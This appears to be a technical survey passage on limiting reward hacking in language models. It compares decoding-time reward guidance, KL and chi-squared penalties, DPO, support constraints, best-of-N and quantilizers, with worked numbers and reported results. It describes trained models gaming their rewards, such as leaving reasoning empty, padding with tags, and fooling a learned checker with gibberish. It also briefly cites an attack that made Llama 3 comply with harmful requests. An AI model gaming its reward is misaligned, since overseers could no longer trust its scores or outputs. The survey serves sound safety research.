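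Top-p is a support constraint that works one token at a time. Qiu and colleagues use it to keep the text grammatical and coherent. Unlike the mask, it depends on context, so it will usually exclude a foreign word in the middle of an English sentence even if that word is common in the training data.

Even with a limit on each token, the whole reply can move far from the base model. If a program samples at random from the tokens that pass top-p with p = 0.8, the divergence from the base model is at most −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, per token, and so at most 7.1 nats over 32 tokens. A search that picks tokens by their reward can diverge much more. A token with a probability of 5% can pass top-p, and always choosing such a token adds 3.0 nats each time. After 32 tokens the divergence is 96 nats, compared with 2.5 for best-of-32. Real replies are probably much closer to the base model, but Qiu and colleagues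 do not report the divergence, and the two rules do not prevent it from growing with the length of the reply.

Most related methods keep the base model's preferences in the score as well as in the list of candidates. Troshin and colleagues describe the standard practice as giving each token that passes top-k or top-p a score of

ln(base probability) + β · reward,

and every other token a score of minus infinity. The constant β sets how much the reward counts. If two tokens have base probabilities of 0.60 and 0.02 and β is 1, the rarer token needs a reward 3.4 points higher to become equally likely. In SAFFRON-1, the slightest advantage in reward is enough once both tokens have passed.

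The order of the two operations also matters. Rashid and colleagues apply top-k after adding the reward, so a high reward can bring an unlikely token into the list. With β = 2, a reward advantage of 7 points makes up for a base probability of one in a million. If the reward model is wrong about rare tokens, its errors can therefore add them to the list, which the standard practice of applying top-k first prevents.

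Earlier methods had a computational reason to keep the list of candidate tokens short. In Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), the reward model scores each of k candidates separately at every step, so a longer list takes more computation. With a model that scores the whole vocabulary at once, a search could consider every token without extra computation. The only remaining reason to exclude unlikely tokens is that their scores may be unreliable or the text they lead to may be bad.

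### Alternatives to an infinite penalty

Troshin and colleagues use a gentler method for tokens that are rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Their model scores a next token as a baseline for the text so far plus the change that the token makes. During training, they pick one random token from the vocabulary at each position and push its change towards zero. A token absent from the data should therefore score close to the baseline, so the reward model neither encourages nor discourages it.

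In the example with A, B and C, suppose the baseline is 1. C's score would then be about 1 instead of 9, and the search would still choose B. But if A and C were the only candidates, the search would choose C, because the baseline treats an unseen token as average. The mask treats an unseen token as the worst possible choice, so it would force the search to take A, with a score of −4.

Troshin and colleagues tested their safeguard separately, which Qiu and colleagues did not. Without it, the text was slightly less fluent and about equally toxic. The test allowed only the base model's 20 most likely tokens as candidates, so it shows a small benefit on top of that restriction, but not what effect the safeguard would have without it.

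*GenARM* (2024) changes the form of the score instead. Its reward for a token is the logarithm of a probability, and the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one, so no token can score above zero, and when one token's score rises, others must fall. Proposition 1 does not apply to this model, because the bias of an unseen token affects the scores of all the others and so receives a gradient. That gradient still provides no information about whether the unseen token is good, but the design at least rules out an isolated score of 9.

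### Sampling chunks from the base model

A search can also stay near the base model by considering only text that the base model has written. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a chunk-level beam search. For each of W partial responses, the base model samples K possible next chunks of L tokens each. The search scores all the extended responses, keeps the best W and repeats. With W = 1 and chunks as long as the whole response, this is best-of-K. With one-token chunks and unlimited samples, it becomes a beam search over the entire vocabulary.

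Zhou and colleagues argue that a small K implicitly limits divergence from the base model. When W is 1, each round is a best-of-K selection, so the best-of-N formula gives the limit. For K = 4, a 100-token response generated as a single chunk can diverge by at most 0.64 nats. Splitting it into five-token chunks requires 20 selections and raises the limit to 12.7 nats. Shorter chunks give the search more control but also let it diverge further, and Zhou and colleagues warn that too much steering can lead to overoptimization.

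Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggest that the best chunk length depends on the task. They scored partial responses by how much more probable the text was under a small tuned model than under its untuned version, and measured the results with a separate reward model that stood in for true reward. Short chunks worked best for making film reviews positive, where changing single words is often enough, and chunks of intermediate length worked best for summaries. They attribute the difference to partial scores predicting the final result better for film reviews, the simpler task.

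Sampling is also easier to apply than a token mask. SAFFRON-1's reward model works only with language models that share its tokenizer, but any reward model can score a chunk, because a chunk is ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues used 100-token chunks to steer GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct without needing its internal probabilities. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on an instruction-following test rose from 16.0% to 20.1%.

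More recent work casts some doubt on whether selecting token by token is worthwhile. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They set a limit on the average harm and use a small set of examples to calculate how heavily the search must penalize harm to meet it. The calculated penalty solves this constrained problem for methods that sample whole responses, but it is only a heuristic for methods that steer each token.

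Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the methods Chittepu and colleagues tested that don't retrain the language model. SAFFRON-1 beat best-of-N in a different comparison, which counted only harmful replies and gave every method the same amount of computation.

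## Penalizing distance from the base model during training

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, whereas a search at answering time can remove unwanted tokens from its list of candidates. To limit the change, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the new model's distance from the base model.

### The objective and its per-token form

Training looks for the model π that maximizes

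average proxy reward − β · KL(π‖base).

The average is over prompts and the responses that π generates for them. The constant β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence. With β = 2, moving 3 nats from the base model improves the objective only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 6 points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call this constant λ. It has the opposite effect to the β in Troshin and colleagues' token scores, where a larger value gives the reward more weight.

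The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes applying the penalty to every token, although the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of a response. Each token's penalty is its log-probability under the new model minus its log-probability under the base model, multiplied by β. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, these differences add up to the log-ratio for the whole response.

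Suppose β is 0.5 and a response of three tokens has a proxy reward of 2:

| Token | Probability, new model | Probability, base model | Log-ratio | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.55 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 | 2.35 |

The total is 1.80. The third token gets a small bonus because the new model is less likely to write it than the base model was. Averaged over many samples, these bonuses can't outweigh the penalties, since KL divergence is never negative.

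Some programs use a formula that never gives a bonus. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT used the plain log-ratio, while DeepSeekMath used base/new + ln(new/base) − 1, which has the same average. For the three tokens above, this formula gives 0.43, 0 and 0.31.

### The best model under the penalty

The formula that Monteiro Paes and colleagues use for the best possible model follows from this objective in a few steps. Write b(y) for the base model's probability of a response y, and r(y) for its proxy reward. The objective is then

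Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / b(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β · ln e^(r(y)/β), the bracket equals −β · ln( π(y) / (b(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) ). The products b(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z, to get a probability distribution:

π*(y) = b(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* turns the objective into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore π*, the base model reweighted by e^(r/β).

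*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative frequency from the base model. If the base model writes one correct proof ten times as often as another, so does π*, although actual training often still reduces diversity.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, e^(r/β) as the strength of the evidence for each response, and π* as the posterior. Suppose β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, so e^(r/β) equals that probability. If the base model writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.9 and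 0.1, the products are 0.63 and 0.03. Dividing 0.63 by the sum of the products gives A a posterior probability of about 95%, which is the share of the base model's inoffensive responses that are A.

On this view, the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward model. Without it, the model that maximizes reward always returns the highest-scoring response to a prompt, or one of several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking.

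They concede that their interpretation offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't account for how reliable the reward is. At β = 1, a 17-point advantage counts as evidence of 24 million to one, whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar responses or none. Raising β weakens all the evidence equally, including scores based on plenty of data.

### A one-in-a-million response

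Suppose the base model writes a certain bad response once in a million attempts. The reward model mistakenly scores it 20 and gives every other response a 3. The bad response's share of the optimal policy depends on β:

| β | Factor by which its odds rise, e^(17/β) | Share of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 million | 96% |
| 1.23 | 1 million | 50% |
| 2 | 4,900 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 70 | 0.007% |

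The bad response has half of the probability when its advantage in score equals β · ln(1,000,000), or 13.8β points. Making a response ten times rarer raises this threshold by only 2.3β points. The KL penalty therefore discounts rare responses, but a large enough scoring error can still make any response that the base model can produce likely. χ² regularization restrains such responses more because its penalty grows much faster with the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's.

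A β of 4 is safe in this example, but it also suppresses good responses. Suppose the base model writes an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts and the reward model correctly scores it 8. If we ignore the bad response, the excellent answer makes up 13% of the optimal policy's responses at β = 1 and 0.35% at β = 4.

A real training run may stop well short of the optimum. If it sampled 100,000 responses from a model close to the base model, there would be only a 10% chance that the bad response was among them, and training cannot reinforce a response that was never sampled. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train models to convergence, so the models typically stay fairly close to the base model even without an explicit penalty. Stopping early also works as a constraint, but a longer run could still reach the bad response through a series of intermediate ones.

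### How the penalty performs in training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the penalty directly by training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. It uses the larger model gpt-oss-120b in place of true reward. The trained models showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The paper notes that this agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that the penalty did not measurably improve true reward.

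The penalty weights may have been too small. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. Unless the judge's scores covered a very narrow range, even the strongest penalty in the test would have allowed large departures from the base model. But a stronger penalty would not fully prevent reward hacking, which can occur even at a small KL divergence.

The path that training takes also affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, which periodically replace the base model in the penalty with the current model. If every round reaches its optimum, the model after i rounds is the base model multiplied by e^(i·r/β), the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/i. Yet resets worked better than either a weak penalty from the start or a penalty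 that weakened on a schedule. The paper's explanation is that each new penalty keeps the model near a region, reached in the previous round, where the reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the formula for π* in reverse, to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / b(y) ) + β · ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown ln Z cancels. The training program can therefore replace each reward with a log-ratio and adjust the language model until these log-ratios predict the judges' choices.

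DPO's penalty is implicit, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) argues that it weakens as the new model moves away from the base model, which is when it matters most. DPO usually trains on responses that the base model wrote, and these represent the new model's output less and less as the two models diverge. The implicit penalty therefore approximates a KL penalty only near the base model. Farther away, training can raise the probability of responses for which nobody has recorded a preference.

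Nguyen and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to comparisons whose responses have become more probable under the new model, with a limit on extreme weights. They report less overoptimization, particularly when β is small. However, their proof assumes that the base model and the new model have the same support. In practice, reweighting can't provide information about responses the base model never wrote for the data.

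### Constraining support instead of distance

Distance from the base model is only a proxy for distance from the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that a weak penalty lets the model leave the region where the reward model is accurate, while a penalty strong enough to prevent this also blocks good responses that are far from the base model but well inside that data.

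For example, a style of answer might be common in the reward data but appear only once in 10,000 of the base model's responses. The KL penalty counts a switch to that style as a move of 9.2 nats, even though the reward model can score it reliably. Behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which Dai and colleagues propose, would not penalize the switch.

BSPO needs an estimate of which text the reward data cover. Dai and colleagues get it from the reward model, which keeps its original output layer for predicting the next token alongside the layer that gives the score. They train the model to predict both the judges' preferences and the next token in the reward data, with a weight of 0.01 on next-token prediction. A token counts as supported if the model gives it a probability above 0.0001 in its context.

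The method modifies PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial response. Each step of training has four parts:

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response and checks which of its tokens are supported.
3. PPO makes a token more likely if the result was better than the critic expected, and less likely if it was worse.
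4. The critic updates its predictions. After a supported token it learns the usual target, the reward so far plus the predicted value of what follows. After an unsupported token, the target is −15, which is lower than any real value.

If the critic values a partial response at 2, an unsupported next token therefore appears to lower that value by 17 points, even if the reward model would give the finished response an excellent score. Like SAFFRON-1's mask, BSPO treats tokens outside the data as the worst possible choice. But BSPO evaluates each token in context and trains the model to avoid unsupported ones, so the model needs no mask when it generates a response.

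For an idealized version of the algorithm, Dai and colleagues prove that each update improves the model until it reaches the highest proxy reward possible using only supported tokens. Once the model uses only such tokens, the constraint leaves their values unchanged. Because the proof concerns proxy reward, it provides no protection against errors within the supported region. The threshold also applies to each token separately, so a 20-token response passes easily if each token has a probability of 50%, even though the whole response has a probability of about one in a million. BSPO might therefore allow the bad response in the earlier example.

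To test whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy, Dai and colleagues collected responses from ordinary PPO training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. In three runs, the reward model picked the better response in 76%, 72% and 75% of pairs when the PPO response was supported, and in 58%, 62% and 59% when it was not. Unfamiliar text may not explain the whole gap, because unsupported responses became more common later in training, when PPO had also had more time to find responses that the reward model overrates.

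In the main experiments, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B provided the true reward and relabelled 30,000 comparisons. Dai and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels, then used the proxies to train Alpaca-7B. Proxy reward rose under every method. True reward eventually fell under most of the alternatives, but it kept rising under BSPO and reached the highest level. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply when ordinary methods began to overoptimize, but stayed low with BSPO. BSPO also kept improving true reward at KL divergences where training with a KL penalty had already begun to fail, at each of several penalty strengths.

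Another experiment used human-style judgements. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on the original preference data, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses. The ratings below are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 100-point lead implies a win rate of about 64%. The starting model's rating was 1178.

| Method | Rating after 79 steps | Rating after 158 steps | Win rate against starting model after 158 steps |
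|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 1202 | 1195 | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 61.5% |

This experiment had no run with a KL penalty alone, so the evidence that BSPO beats the KL penalty comes only from the tests in which another reward model replaced the judge. BSPO's published pseudo-code also keeps a KL penalty. Dai and colleagues say they made the comparison with KL-only training fair, but their table of settings does not list the penalty's weight. It is therefore hard to tell how well the support constraint would work by itself.

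The support threshold does not need precise tuning. Values from 0.0001 to 0.000001 all prevented overoptimization. Improvement was slower at 0.001, possibly because that threshold rejects ordinary tokens, and at 0.0000001, possibly because it admits unfamiliar ones. When 15% of the comparisons were mislabeled, every method did worse, but BSPO still did best. Dai and colleagues warn that unfamiliar prompts are a harder problem, because the reward data may contain no supported response to them.

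### What training recipes of 2025 and 2026 do

Many recent recipes drop the KL term when a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing it with a math problem's known solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, because a model can find flaws in a learned reward more easily than in a programmed check.

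*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, is a frequently cited example of training without the KL penalty. It concludes that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move very far from its starting point. This shows that the penalty would get in the way, but the argument is incomplete because removing the penalty is safe only if the reward stays reliable that far from the starting point. *DAPO*'s automatic check, which gives a response 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, is supposed to provide that reliability. *DAPO* justifies using this check on the grounds that reward models tend to invite reward hacking.

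*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows *DAPO* and sets β to zero for its rule-based rewards. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, also sets it to zero. It relies on clipping, which, as in PPO, limits how much each update can change a token's probability but not the total change.

A learned checker does not justify dropping the penalty in the same way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based programs for checking mathematical answers with language models that do the same job. One model trained specifically for checking did well on a fixed test set. But after about 450 iterations of training against it, the reward it gave had risen far above GPT-4o's assessment, and accuracy then collapsed. Most of the responses it wrongly accepted were single symbols or gibberish, which a KL penalty would discourage. Training against the rule-based checker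 did not cause this problem.

Other recipes keep the penalty to stabilize training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing it easily led to collapse, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. At that value, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of a response by e^10,000, so the penalty barely changes the optimal policy. Its benefit must come from its effect on the course of training. The penalty did not prevent reward hacking. Some responses left the reasoning section empty, and after the researchers added a reward for length, others padded the text with extra formatting tags.

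*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from the version of the model that generated the current batch. Its controlled experiments train small models from scratch, so there is no base model to stay near. The experiments use GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a response. Because the reference changes as the model trains, this kind of penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the model can move in total.

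Some papers also penalize distance from the initial model to retain its earlier abilities. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the penalty only to tokens that the reward neither encourages nor discourages. It also trains the new model to imitate the initial model's answers to general prompts. In image generation, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) takes its rewards from a model that judges images against written criteria. It uses a penalty weight β of 0.01 for creating images and 0.02 for editing them, to preserve what the image generator learned in pretraining and prevent a collapse in variety.

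*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, includes a KL penalty in its training objective but varies its strength by subject, making it weak or omitting it for mathematics. The recipe also includes a support constraint. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens when the model generates training responses. To keep the two stages consistent, the training program applies the same restriction when it updates the model. DeepSeek reports that this combination helps the model avoid mixing languages.

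The company's next model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses KL divergence for another purpose in its final training stage. Developers first train more than ten specialist models, then train a single model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from them. This keeps the final model close to the specialists, which have already moved away from the base model during their own training. The final model can pick up any reward hacking that a specialist has learned, because matching the specialist's behaviour lowers the penalty.

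## Limiting how hard one selects among samples

A developer can also limit reward hacking without training anything, by changing how a program chooses among samples from the base model. The simplest setting to change is N, the number of samples in best-of-N. Other methods add randomness to the choice, so the program does not always pick the highest-scoring sample.

### The limit that N sets

Best-of-N's divergence from the base model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, the formula given earlier, regardless of the reward model's quality. At N = 16, this limit is 1.8 nats.

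The formula follows from giving each response a rank u, the fraction of the base model's output that scores lower. A single sample's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of N samples ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density of its rank is N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities, ln N + (N − 1) · ln u, over the responses that best-of-N returns. The average of ln u over those responses is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

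*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) credits the result to Beirami and colleagues, who proved it as an upper bound for a finite set of responses with no tied scores. The divergence is smaller when the base model often gives the same response, and it is zero for any N when the model always does.

N also limits the probability of returning any particular response. Best-of-N can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given response in N attempts is at most N times its probability under the base model. When N is 100, a one-in-a-million response has at most a 0.01% chance of being returned.

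### Quantilizers

While at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best options instead of taking the very best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal with the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, which would do so without regard to whether it caused a crash.

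A quantilizer for a language model ranks responses by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the base model's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, each kept response becomes 100 times as likely as under the base model, and the rest are never sampled.

The safety guarantee follows directly. Let h(y) be the harm that response y would do, which may be zero but not negative, and let b(y) be its base probability. The quantilizer's probability for y is at most b(y)/q, so

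expected harm ≤ Σ (b(y)/q) · h(y) = (1/q) · (expected harm under the base model).

The guarantee holds even if nobody can measure h and the reward model gives the most harmful responses the highest scores. If the base model writes a bad response once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it at most once in 10,000. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the same response made up 96% of the optimal policy's output when its score was 17 points too high. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the error makes no difference.

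A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many samples and returning a random one from the top fraction q. In the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 is bad but scores highest, best-of-4,096 returned the bad response 98% of the time. Picking at random from the top 41 of 4,096 samples returns it about 10% of the time and gives an average true reward of 1.9 instead of −4.9. Drawing more samples makes the approximation more accurate without increasing the risk, because q alone determines how hard the program selects.

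The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is already safe enough. If the base model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, q = 0.01 permits harmful answers every time. Qiu and colleagues' attack made Llama 3 comply with about 90% of the harmful requests in one test set, and in that case the guarantee would not limit harmful answers at all. Even rare responses add up over many answers. A response that appears once in 10,000 answers would appear about 100 times in a million, whereas the base model would have produced it once.

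The factor of 1/q applies to each selection, so it compounds in a search that selects repeatedly. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a response can become about a million times as likely, so the guarantee is most useful when the quantilizer selects whole responses.

### Coverage, and a limit on every method

Quantilizers limit harm without any assumption about the reward model. Huang and colleagues instead assume that the reward model's average error is known, and ask how good the chosen response can be. Their algorithms may sample responses from the base model, look up their probabilities and score them with the reward model. Regret is the gap in average true reward between the algorithm's policy and a better policy π*, called the comparator.

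The difficulty depends on how often the base model writes the responses that the comparator favours. The coverage coefficient measures this:

C = Σ π*(y) · π*(y)/b(y).

C is how many times more likely the comparator is than the base model to give a response, averaged over the comparator's responses. A high C means poor coverage. If good answers make up 1% of the base model's output and the comparator samples only from those, each one becomes 100 times as likely, and C is 100.

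Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's samples. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection algorithm and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

The table gives this limit for rewards between 0 and 1. The values in its first column hold if the comparator samples only from the good answers, in proportion to their base probabilities.

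| Share of base output that is good | C | Minimum regret, ε = 0.01 | Minimum regret, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 16 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.25% | 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The square root arises because errors can concentrate on the responses that matter most. A reward model with ε = 0.01 might be wrong by 0.01 on every response, or it might be right on 99% of responses and wrong by 0.1 on the remaining 1%, which could be the good ones. Drawing more samples from the base model can't show which is the case, because the same flawed model scores every sample. The result describes the worst case, so an actual task may be much easier.

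### Why best-of-N can get worse with more samples

Huang and colleagues also give an upper limit on the regret of best-of-N. Apart from constant factors, it is the sum of two terms:

C · ln(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The second rises because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it is under the base model. The mean squared error over returned responses can therefore be up to N times that over the base model's samples. With ε = 0.01, the typical error on a returned response could reach 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.5 at N = 2,500.

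A single rare, overrated response can cause a large loss. If one response in 2,500 has a true reward of 0.45 but a score of 0.95, and all the others correctly score 0.9, then ε is 0.01. Going from best-of-25 to best-of-2,500 lowers the average true reward from about 0.90 to 0.62. Huang and colleagues prove that regret can grow with √N in this way, up to logarithmic factors, though it doesn't on every task.

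Tuning N helps, but in some cases best-of-N still can't reach the lowest possible regret. Even with the ideal N, its regret can shrink as slowly as ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward error, while the lower limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. An eightfold reduction in reward error could then cut best-of-N's regret only fourfold. The ideal N also varies from prompt to prompt, and developers usually can't know it.

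Best-of-N does better when no response is much more than C times as likely under the comparator as under the base model. This is true if answers are either right or wrong and the comparator samples the right ones in proportion to their base probabilities, because each right answer then becomes exactly C times as likely. Well-tuned best-of-N then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible regret.

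### A penalty that makes weights grow linearly

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of samples from the degree of caution. It aims for the policy π that maximizes

average proxy reward − β · χ²(π‖base),

where the χ² divergence is half the base model's average of (π(y)/b(y) − 1)². This equals (C − 1)/2, with C calculated for π instead of the comparator, so the penalty directly limits how far the policy can rely on responses that the base model covers poorly.

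Setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives the best policy:

π(y) = b(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}.

The cut-off λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. A response scoring below λ gets zero probability. Above λ, its weight grows linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
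2. Find the λ for which the average weight, max{0, (r − λ)/β}, over the N responses is 1.
3. Go through the responses in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.

The last step is standard rejection sampling. Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the highest possible score is 1, and β is 0.15. Then λ is 0.4, and the weights are 0, 0, 1.33 and 2.67. The largest possible weight is (1 − 0.4)/0.15, or 4. The program accepts the response scoring 0.6 with probability one third and the one scoring 0.8 with probability two thirds, and never accepts the others. Four samples are too few here, because the program would reject all of them 22% of the time.

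The number of samples needed is roughly the range of the rewards divided by β, whereas rejection sampling for the KL-penalized policy could need a number exponential in that ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, these are about 10 and 22,000 samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The next table compares the methods when both examples from the previous section are possible. The excellent answer appears once in 1,000 attempts and is correctly scored 8. The bad response appears once in a million attempts and is mistakenly scored 20. All other responses score 3. The two penalties use different scales for β, so equal values would not mean equal caution.

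| Method | Excellent answer | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.01 | 50% | 0.17% |

The KL penalty does worst because a score of 20 outweighs the bad response's rarity. Weakening the penalty to favour the excellent answer would favour the bad one much more. The χ² penalty can make the excellent answer common while keeping the bad one rare, but only because the bad one is 1,000 times rarer to begin with. If both appeared once in 1,000 attempts, a model using the χ² penalty with β = 0.01 would return the bad response every time.

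A quantilizer does about as well as the χ² penalty here, but when scores are nearly equal, the quantilizer still discards all but the top fraction q, which adds risk for almost no gain. The χ² penalty keeps sampling close to the base model unless the scores differ by an amount comparable to β.

Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, InferenceTimePessimism matches the lower limit on regret up to a constant factor. They also cite a proof that with a KL penalty, sometimes no choice of β achieves this. For a fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows, so extra computation can't push performance below a certain level. But the right β is ε/√C, and developers will rarely know ε or C, so in practice they need to tune β on examples with known answers.

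### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192. The reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ArmoRM, which is based on Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model's when Mistral-7B wrote the responses and N was 8,192.

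| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| Llama-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ArmoRM | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made Mistral worse than a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism still improved it. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did better than InferenceTimePessimism, and on GSM8K the gap was far larger than the margin of error. Across all four base models, InferenceTimePessimism won ten of the 11 comparisons that used OASST and tied the other, but best-of-N won seven of the 11 that used ArmoRM. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

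The comparison was biased towards InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but fixed N at a very high value for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N performed about as well when N was properly tuned. They attribute this to the tasks having only right and wrong answers, a case where best-of-N should do well in theory. The experiments therefore support the claim that InferenceTimePessimism is safer when N is large and untuned, but they do not test whether it can beat best-of-N with a tuned N on tasks with finer grades of quality. A small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

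On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM scored a correct answer higher than every wrong one, so a large best-of-N search would always get that question right. Pessimism can only reduce accuracy in such a case, because it sometimes returns a response with a lower score.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N also draws N responses, but then picks one at random with a probability proportional to e^(score/β). A β near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β gives an ordinary sample from the base model. Aminian and colleagues prove that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence from the base model is at most

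ln( N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(−1/β)) ).

With β = 0.25, this limit is 3.9 nats at N = 512 and never exceeds 4 nats however large N becomes, while the limit for ordinary best-of-N keeps growing.

As N increases, soft best-of-N approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) cite a proof in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Soft best-of-N therefore approaches the same exponential weighting, and with enough samples a badly overrated response could receive most of the probability. A moderate N prevents this because soft best-of-N can only return a response it has drawn.

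Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-N with a 1-billion-parameter language model on prompts from AttaQ, a dataset for finding safety weaknesses, and used another language model to judge true reward. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline. They also identified conditions under which, in theory, soft best-of-N has a lower upper bound on regret than ordinary best-of-N, but this is weaker evidence because a lower upper bound does not guarantee lower regret.

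If the reward model is accurate, there is little to gain from softening the choice, because ordinary best-of-N is already close to the limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated, for values of N up to 10,000. A calculation with normally distributed scores (standard deviation 1) gives a similar picture:

| N | Divergence, in nats | Average score of best-of-N | Highest possible average at that divergence |
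|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.04 | 3.24 |

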